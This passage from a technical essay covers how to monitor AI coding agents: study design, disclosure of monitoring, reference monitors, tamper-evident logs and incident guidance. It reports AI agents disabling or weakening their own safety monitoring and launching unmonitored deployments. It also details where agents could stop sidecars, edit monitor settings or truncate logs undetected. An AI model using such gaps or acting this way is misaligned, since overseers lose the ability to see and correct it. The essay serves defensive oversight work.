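runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of finding a real difference of size δ.

For a slowdown of 4.5% and run times that vary by 20%, the operator would need roughly 310 runs in each group. At the lowest variation that Bühler and colleagues measured, 7%, the operator would need 38 runs per group, and at the highest, 85%, about 5,600.

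If run times vary by 20%, the five runs per group that Bao and colleagues used are enough to reliably detect only slowdowns of about 35% or more. With the three runs per group that Zheng and colleagues used, the minimum is about 46%. Both figures are too low, because the formula is less accurate for such small groups. A measured slowdown of 4.5% from five runs per group would be consistent with anything from a 20% speed-up to a 29% slowdown.

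The published tests therefore suggest that these monitors are unlikely to double an agent's running time, but the tests can't distinguish a 3% overhead from a 10% one. Neither paper reports the spread, which may have been smaller than 20%.

The operator can reduce the number of runs by replaying a saved list of tool calls without the model. If this lowers the spread to 2%, the formula gives about three runs per group, though ten would be safer. However, a replay shows only how much the monitor slows the tools, not whether the agent would have acted differently.

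A small test that finds no difference is also weak evidence that there is none. To show that the monitor has little effect, the operator can choose an acceptable limit, say 10% in either direction, and test whether the difference lies within it. If the spread is 20% and the monitor has no effect, this test needs about 69 runs per group for the same 80% power.

Changes in behavior can take even more runs to detect. If the agent mentions the nightly job in 40% of closing messages without the monitor and 50% with it, detecting the difference takes about 385 runs per group. If the monitor raised the rate of some rare action from 1% to 2%, detecting the increase would take about 2,300 runs per group.

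### What agents do when told they are watched

An operator can measure the monitor's effect by comparing runs with it on and off. To measure the effect of the agent knowing about the monitor, the operator has to keep it on in every run and vary the information about it in the prompt.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied what the prompt said about observation. In each of 100 sessions, four agents using GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. Each of five versions of the prompt was used in 20 sessions. In two versions, the agents were told that they were under observation, and one of these named university researchers as the observers. The third named an automated auditing system. In the fourth, the agents were told that researchers were the intended audience but weren't monitoring the session, and in the fifth,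 that they were completely isolated and unmonitored.

The main measure was how much the ratio of different words to total words changed between the first and last rounds. The ratio rose by 24.9% and 24.2% in the two groups with unspecified or human observers, by 22.2% with the automated auditor and by 17.7% with the passive audience. The differences between the five groups were statistically significant (p = 0.031), but judging by the reported test, the prompt explained only about 11% of the variation between sessions. It explained about 45% of the variation in message length, and messages were longest for the passive audience.

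The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a notice changes how agents write. It doesn't show that agents can detect a monitor, though the title might suggest this, because they only responded to a sentence in the prompt. It also didn't measure whether they followed instructions or reported their work honestly. The two measures may overlap, since longer texts tend to repeat more words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones, but the gap is only two or three percentage points, and a significant difference across five groups doesn't establish that these particular groups differ.

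The study's prompts also mix awareness of a monitor with awareness of a test. Those naming human researchers or the automated auditor as observers also described the session as a behavioural experiment, so either belief could have caused the effect. An agent that believes it is in a test may assume that the invoices are invented and its mistakes will harm nobody, which could make it careless. Believing it has a monitor could instead make it careful, because it may assume that the invoices are real and somebody will check its work. Separating the two beliefs would take at least four groups, one for each combination of "this is a test" or "this is real work" with "a monitor is running" or "no monitor is running".

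Every version of the prompt mentioned observation, although the prompt of an agent with an undisclosed monitor usually doesn't. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that telling someone they are unwatched gives them information they could reasonably doubt, whereas a model whose prompt mentions no observer has no idea of one. The second claim seems too strong for a coding agent, which may know about monitoring from its training or find references to it in the project's files. But the distinction is still useful for experiments, which should include a group that is told nothing about observation.

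### Whether to tell the agent

The main argument for undisclosed monitoring is that it shows representative behaviour. Suppose an agent fails to mention an unrequested job in 60% of sessions when it is not told about monitoring, and in 30% when it is. An operator who monitors one session in ten, and gives notice only in those, would measure a rate of 30%, although the rate across all sessions would be 57%.

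One reply is that this error arises only because some sessions have the notice and others don't. If every session has it, 30% is the ordinary rate. The operator can also record every session and choose at random afterwards which ones to review. The agent can't behave differently in the reviewed sessions, because it has already finished when the operator chooses. A supporter of undisclosed monitoring could answer that the notice might improve only the behaviour the agent expects to be recorded, which would make the trace look better than the work actually was.

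Monitors are also hard to keep secret for long. Zheng and colleagues, for example, have published both a description of AgentSight and its code, and future models may learn about such tools in training.

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it deters misbehaviour. If a notice halves the number of unreported jobs, that is a benefit in itself. But an agent that behaves well only because of the notice may behave worse if it comes to believe that nobody is watching. An operator may want to find this out before deployment, which is a reason to omit the notice in at least some tests. In ordinary use, preventing harm usually matters more than learning how the agent behaves when it thinks it is unwatched, which favours disclosure.

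A notice of monitoring may also work for reasons other than deterrence. An employee may fear losing a job, but it isn't clear what an agent would fear after its session ends. The notice might instead remind the agent to be thorough. The operator could test this by replacing the notice with a request to list every change. If the request works just as well, there is little reason to think the notice works by deterrence.

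Honesty is another reason to disclose monitoring, and especially a reason not to deny it falsely. In Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's experiment, two of the prompts said that nobody was recording the agents' responses, although the researchers kept and analysed the messages. If operators do this often, agents have less reason to believe them when they tell the truth. Suppose half of all sessions are monitored, and operators deny monitoring in all of the unmonitored sessions and 40% of the monitored ones. An agent that knew these figures should still put the chance of a monitor at 29% after a denial. The loss of trust matters when an operator needs the agent to believe something else, such as that the invoices are real.

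An operator who doesn't mention the monitor makes no false statement, and operators don't normally describe every program on the machine to the agent. But this defence doesn't help if the agent asks whether anyone is recording the session, because the operator then has to disclose the monitor, refuse to answer or lie.

The argument from accountability is mostly about people. A sidecar may record a colleague's edits and customers' personal data as well as the agent's actions. These people need to know the record exists before they can correct it or object to how the operator uses it. The operator could tell them without telling the agent, but an agent that reads the project's documents and email may find the same announcement.

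A middle course is to tell the agent that it is monitored but not how. The prompt might include the sentence "Activity in this session is recorded and may be reviewed" but omit the vantage points, the alerting rules and how the operator chooses sessions for review. Similarly, a company knows that financial auditors will examine its books but not which invoices they will check.

For ordinary use, this seems better than full disclosure or silence. The notice is honest, can be the same in every session, and doesn't reveal which actions the monitor would miss. Its main drawback is that the operator no longer learns how the agent behaves without it. The operator can estimate the notice's effect by omitting it from a random half of the test runs, though detecting a ten-point change would again take hundreds of runs per group.

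The middle course also depends on keeping the details private, which a readable `trace.log` would make impossible.

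## Whether the agent can alter the monitor or its records

An agent that can read `trace.log` in the shared project directory can usually write to it too. Whether an agent can alter a monitor depends mainly on the permissions of the agent's account, and security engineers have had a standard for judging this since the early 1970s.

### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972, the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James P. Anderson led for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor". This is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource. It has to meet three requirements:

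1. Every attempt goes through it, with no way round.
2. The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third requirement, nobody can be confident that the other two hold. A sidecar that only records isn't a reference monitor, because it doesn't allow or refuse actions. The requirements still apply to it if the first is taken to mean that the sidecar records every action.

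If the sidecar runs as an ordinary program under the agent's account, the agent's processes can stop it, edit its settings and delete its trace, because Linux bases most permissions on the account. This can happen by accident, for example when the agent runs a command to end leftover background processes. A separate container normally hides the sidecar's process from the agent, but any files they share remain exposed.

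A sidecar with separate privileges runs under an account that the agent can't use, and keeps its settings and trace in files that only this account can change. The kernel blocks the agent's attempts to alter these files. This protection fails if the agent can become root or take control of the kernel.

If the monitor is on another machine, an agent with root on its own machine still has no direct access to the stored trace. But a program on the agent's machine, called a sensor, usually has to collect the events and send them to the monitor. An agent with root could stop the sensor or make it send false events, though it couldn't change what had already arrived.

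| Sidecar | Every action recorded | Protection from tampering | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | only while the agent's processes leave it running | none, apart from what a container adds | possibly, but this helps little |
| Separate privileges, same machine | as far as its probes and queue allow | good, unless the agent gains root or control of the kernel | the sidecar perhaps, the kernel no |
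| Another machine | as far as the sensor allows | strong for stored records, weaker for the sensor | the program that receives the records can be very small |

Storing logs on a separate server adds little protection if the operator gives a coding agent a password that also works on that server. A TechRadar columnist recommends giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credentials that the operator can revoke, and keeping records out of the agent's reach.

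Security engineers also use separation of privilege, which means dividing authority so that no account can do something harmful alone. The sensor's account could be allowed to add lines to the remote trace but not to change or delete them. Deleting old lines could require two administrators. An agent that took control of the sensor could then add false lines, but the earlier ones would remain.

The sidecar can be divided in the same way, into a small privileged program that only collects events and an unprivileged one that interprets them. Kernel probes need high privileges, but the code that interprets file names and model replies doesn't. That code also has to process text that the agent wrote, and the National Law Review reports that the US guidance on agent incidents advises assuming that such text may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. Splitting the sidecar reduces the damage that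 a fault in the interpreter can do.

### AgentSight's "tamper-proof" boundaries

Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries where AgentSight observes an agent "tamper-proof", in contrast to monitoring that relies on the agent to cooperate. An ordinary process can't avoid the kernel boundary when it opens a file, because opening a file requires a system call. However, AgentSight itself consists of probes and a background program of about 6,000 lines that reads their output. An administrator can remove the probes or stop the program, and the agent's system calls then continue without a record.

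The paper doesn't state what privileges the agent may have. The claim holds only if the agent and everything it starts have no root access or equivalent on the host, and no way to gain it. Equivalent access includes permission to start privileged containers, because such a container can generally control the host. The monitor's program, settings and output must also belong to an account the agent can't use, and the kernel must have no flaw that would let an ordinary process take control.

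Many coding agents don't meet these conditions. A developer may run an agent under a personal account that can issue administrator commands without a password, so that the agent can install software. The operator could instead give the agent root inside a virtual machine and put the monitor outside that machine, as Livewire did.

Even with the right privileges, "tamper-resistant" would be a more accurate term. People could review 6,000 lines of code, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions. The eBPF verifier checks that a probe is safe to run, not that it records the right events, so it doesn't replace that review. AgentSight reads model traffic through probes on an encryption library inside the harness's process, so that part of its record depends on more than the kernel boundary.

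### The monitor, its settings, its records and its alerts

An operator has to protect four things, and each can fail while the other three still work.

| What to protect | Possible failure | Main protection | Way to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running monitor | it stops and the agent carries on | separate account or machine | heartbeats |
| Configuration | it runs but ignores some of the agent's activity | only an authorised person can change it | comparison with the approved settings |
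| Stored records | lines disappear or change | copies on another machine | tamper-evident log |
| Delivery of alerts | it records a problem and nobody hears of it | recipient list and sending account out of the agent's reach | regular test alerts |

A monitor's configuration is especially hard to protect from coding agents because the settings are often stored in the same repository the agent has to edit, so the agent can change them without breaking any access rule. An overly broad exclusion rule creates the same blind spot whether the operator or the agent wrote it. Many code hosts can require a person to approve changes to chosen files, which protects the settings if the agent can't change that requirement or approve its own edits.

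The sidecar can also include a hash of its current settings in each heartbeat. A receiver on another machine compares it with the hash of the approved settings. This detects an edited settings file, but not a modified sidecar that keeps sending the old hash.

To test alert delivery, the operator can trigger a harmless alert every day and have the recipient confirm it. If no confirmation arrives within ten minutes, a separate system contacts somebody by another route. A fault could still go unnoticed for a little over a day, so an operator who relies on fast alerts needs to test more often.

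### A chain of hashes

Tamper-evident logs protect the stored records by making later changes detectable. The simplest kind links each line to everything before it. Let mᵢ be line i of the trace, H a hash function, and h₀ a fixed starting value. The sidecar computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

and saves hᵢ with the line. The invoice trace has nine lines, so it ends with h₉. If somebody later changes the `crontab` command in line 8, the saved h₈ no longer matches the line. Recomputing h₈ changes the input to h₉, so that value has to change too.

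Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the whole chain, because the hash function is public, and the changed trace will look consistent. To detect the change, the operator needs an earlier copy of h₉ that whoever made the change couldn't access.

Shortening the log is even easier. If somebody deletes lines 8 and 9, the other seven still form a valid chain, and nothing in the file shows that it was once longer. To make such deletions detectable, the sidecar regularly sends the number of lines and the latest hash to another machine, which keeps them as a checkpoint. With the checkpoint (9, h₉), the operator can tell that a seven-line trace is incomplete.

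A checkpoint protects only the lines written before it. If the sidecar sends one at the start of every minute, the checkpoint at 14:08:00 covers seven lines. The two `crontab` lines from 14:08:15 aren't covered until 14:09:00, so somebody could delete them in those 45 seconds without contradicting any checkpoint. Checkpoints don't restore deleted lines, so the operator still needs a copy of the trace elsewhere.

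### Keys that the sidecar erases

The sidecar can protect lines between checkpoints with a secret key. It uses the key to compute a tag for each line, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. If it kept one key throughout, whoever took over the sidecar could use that key to forge tags for the whole trace. It therefore replaces the key after every line:

1. Before the session, the sidecar and a trusted machine share a first key, k₁.
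2. The sidecar tags line 1 with k₁.
3. It computes the next key as k₂ = H(k₁) and erases k₁.
4. It tags line 2 with k₂, computes k₃, erases k₂, and so on.

The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder who takes over the sidecar after line 9 finds k₁₀. Because a hash function is practically impossible to reverse, the intruder can't recover k₈ and put a different command in line 8.

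The intruder can still cut the trace back to seven lines, but can't then add a valid new line 8. The trace has to either stop at line 7 or skip to line 10, and the checker would detect the skip. If the sidecar writes at least one line a minute, even when the agent is idle, the checker would also detect a trace that stopped.

This works only if the sidecar erases each key and no copy survives in a backup or a saved image of the machine's memory. The trusted machine could also forge the entire trace, since it has the first key. If an outsider has to trust the trace, the sidecar can instead use digital signatures, which let others check a line without being able to create one.

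### Merkle trees for long logs

To check one early line against the latest hash in a chain, an investigator has to work through every line after it. This is slow with a million lines, and it may expose customer data that the investigator has no reason to see. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

For four lines with hashes a₁ to a₄, the tree combines them in pairs:

b₁ = H(a₁, a₂), b₂ = H(a₃, a₄), root = H(b₁, b₂)

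To prove that line 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the line, a₄ and b₁. The investigator hashes the line to get a₃, computes b₂ from a₃ and a₄, and computes the root from b₁ and b₂. If this root matches one saved earlier on another machine, the line was in the log when the saved root was computed.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million lines (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new lines only at the end.

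A dishonest keeper could maintain two logs and show two readers different roots. Both readers would receive valid proofs, so to detect this they have to compare roots or get them from the same independent source.

None of these methods can reveal an event that the monitor never recorded. If the sidecar's probes had missed `crontab`, the trace would have had seven lines and a valid chain. The methods also don't protect lines written after a compromise. An intruder who controls the sidecar at 14:08:10 can leave out `crontab`, invent a harmless event and tag it with the current key. Detecting either problem requires a second record from a separate source, such as the scheduler's own log.

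### The OpenAI incidents and the workloads agents launch

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring during ordinary coding work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no system automatically stopped either run. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that neither incident led to a breach of an outside service.

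OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is considering whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Help Net Security adds that the models may not understand why monitoring matters.

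OpenAI plans to distinguish these explanations by using paired evaluations, repeating the agents' decisions from the same point and examining the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation could, for example, give an agent two nearly identical tasks, one involving a monitor and the other an ordinary component of similar importance. If the agent weakened both equally often, careless reading of instructions would be the more likely cause.

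Data from other coding sessions suggests that such behaviour isn't confined to one company's internal work. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used model judges on 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset, SWE-chat, and from internal coding traffic. It found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. This category includes more than tampering with monitors, and judging errors can substantially change a figure this low. If the judges caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, for instance, the true share would be about 1.0%.

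OpenAI's report described several other cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitor continued to watch the agent but not the new deployment. The nightly job in the invoice case raises the same problem on a small scale.

Monitoring therefore has to cover the workloads an agent launches, and the agent shouldn't be responsible for turning it on. The platform that starts the workloads can turn it on instead. In Kubernetes, a component called an admission controller can add the sidecar to every new pod or reject a pod without one. The agent then needs permission to request pods but not to change the controller.

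Monitoring can also be built into a service the workload depends on. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, explains that OpenAI monitors its coding agent Codex in the service that handles requests to the model, out of the agent's reach. That covers a launched agent that uses the same service, but it wouldn't cover the nightly job, which never contacts a model. SMARTmania adds that evaluations are easier to run without monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models. The platform should decide whether an exemption applies, because an agent could choose the wrong category by mistake.

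OpenAI plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. It has also instructed the model that reviews Codex's actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. According to Help Net Security, the company already expected this model to block attempts to bypass security measures, so the new instruction makes explicit what it had left to the model's interpretation.

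### Monitor outages, shutdown and restart

NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026, four days before OpenAI's report. According to The National Law Review, the agencies advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise operators to deny agents access to monitoring processes and logs, keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped records, and test their monitors by simulating attacks on them.

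The Vanguard USA says the shutdown policies that the agencies call for should cover tampering with monitors as well as outages. On a large scale, automatic shutdown can interrupt work often. If an operator runs 1,000 agents and each sidecar fails on average once every 1,000 hours, about one agent will stop every hour, nearly always because of an ordinary fault. The operator could pause the agent first and shut it down only if the sidecar doesn't recover. A pause also preserves the contents of memory for investigators. Either way, the mechanism that stops the agent has to be outside the agent's control.

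The agencies recommend checking before a restart that the monitors, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. In the invoice case, the operator could start a harmless process and look for it in the trace, confirm that a test alert reaches someone, and stop the heartbeats of a dummy agent's sidecar to see whether the dummy shuts down. The National Law Review adds that operators should rebuild from verified copies of the software and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

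A further recommendation is that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising only the runs that a monitor flagged could favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. If hidden text on a web page led an agent to disable its sidecar, the event would fall outside the definition, but the operator would need the same safeguards.

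According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI incidents, and may update its log-management guidance on provenance and forensic evidence as a result.

### Who monitors the monitor

If a second program watches the sidecar, a third could watch the second, and so on. This regress can end fairly soon if each level has a simpler job than the one before. The sidecar has to interpret thousands of events, but the program that checks its heartbeats only has to compare a few numbers and a clock. Under Anderson's third requirement, a natural place to stop is a component small enough for people to verify.

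Two monitors can also check each other. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about four minutes a month. If a fifth of each monitor's downtime instead comes from a shared cause, such as an expired password, both are down together for about an hour and a half a month. A second monitor is therefore much more useful if it has its own credentials, software and administrator.

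The regress is harder to end when the monitor is a language model. According to NDTV Profit, the system OpenAI described on 29 October uses small classifiers to screen models' internal activity, a reviewing model to examine what they flag, and an investigative agent to look into suspicious cases. The investigator can write and run code, but only in an isolated environment. Because it is also an agent, the operator needs a record of its actions too. That record should be easier to check if the investigator has few tools and can't reach the systems it investigates.

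OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the classifiers on for further review. If the classifiers miss 14 cases, this sample has about an even chance of including at least one, and if they miss 59, the chance is about 95%. Reviewing the sample can reveal something the classifiers regularly miss, provided the next reviewer recognises it, but is unlikely to find a single rare case. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model, so the sample doesn't test what that model misses in them.

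The US agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts of an incident and cross-checking those facts with models from a different family, since related models may make the same mistakes. They advise operators to have independent auditors assess their monitoring.

Another reason for outside checks is that the operator can alter the record too. An administrator with access to the sidecar, the trace and the checkpoints could rewrite all three. If a customer might dispute what the agent did, someone other than the operator needs to hold the checkpoints before the dispute begins.
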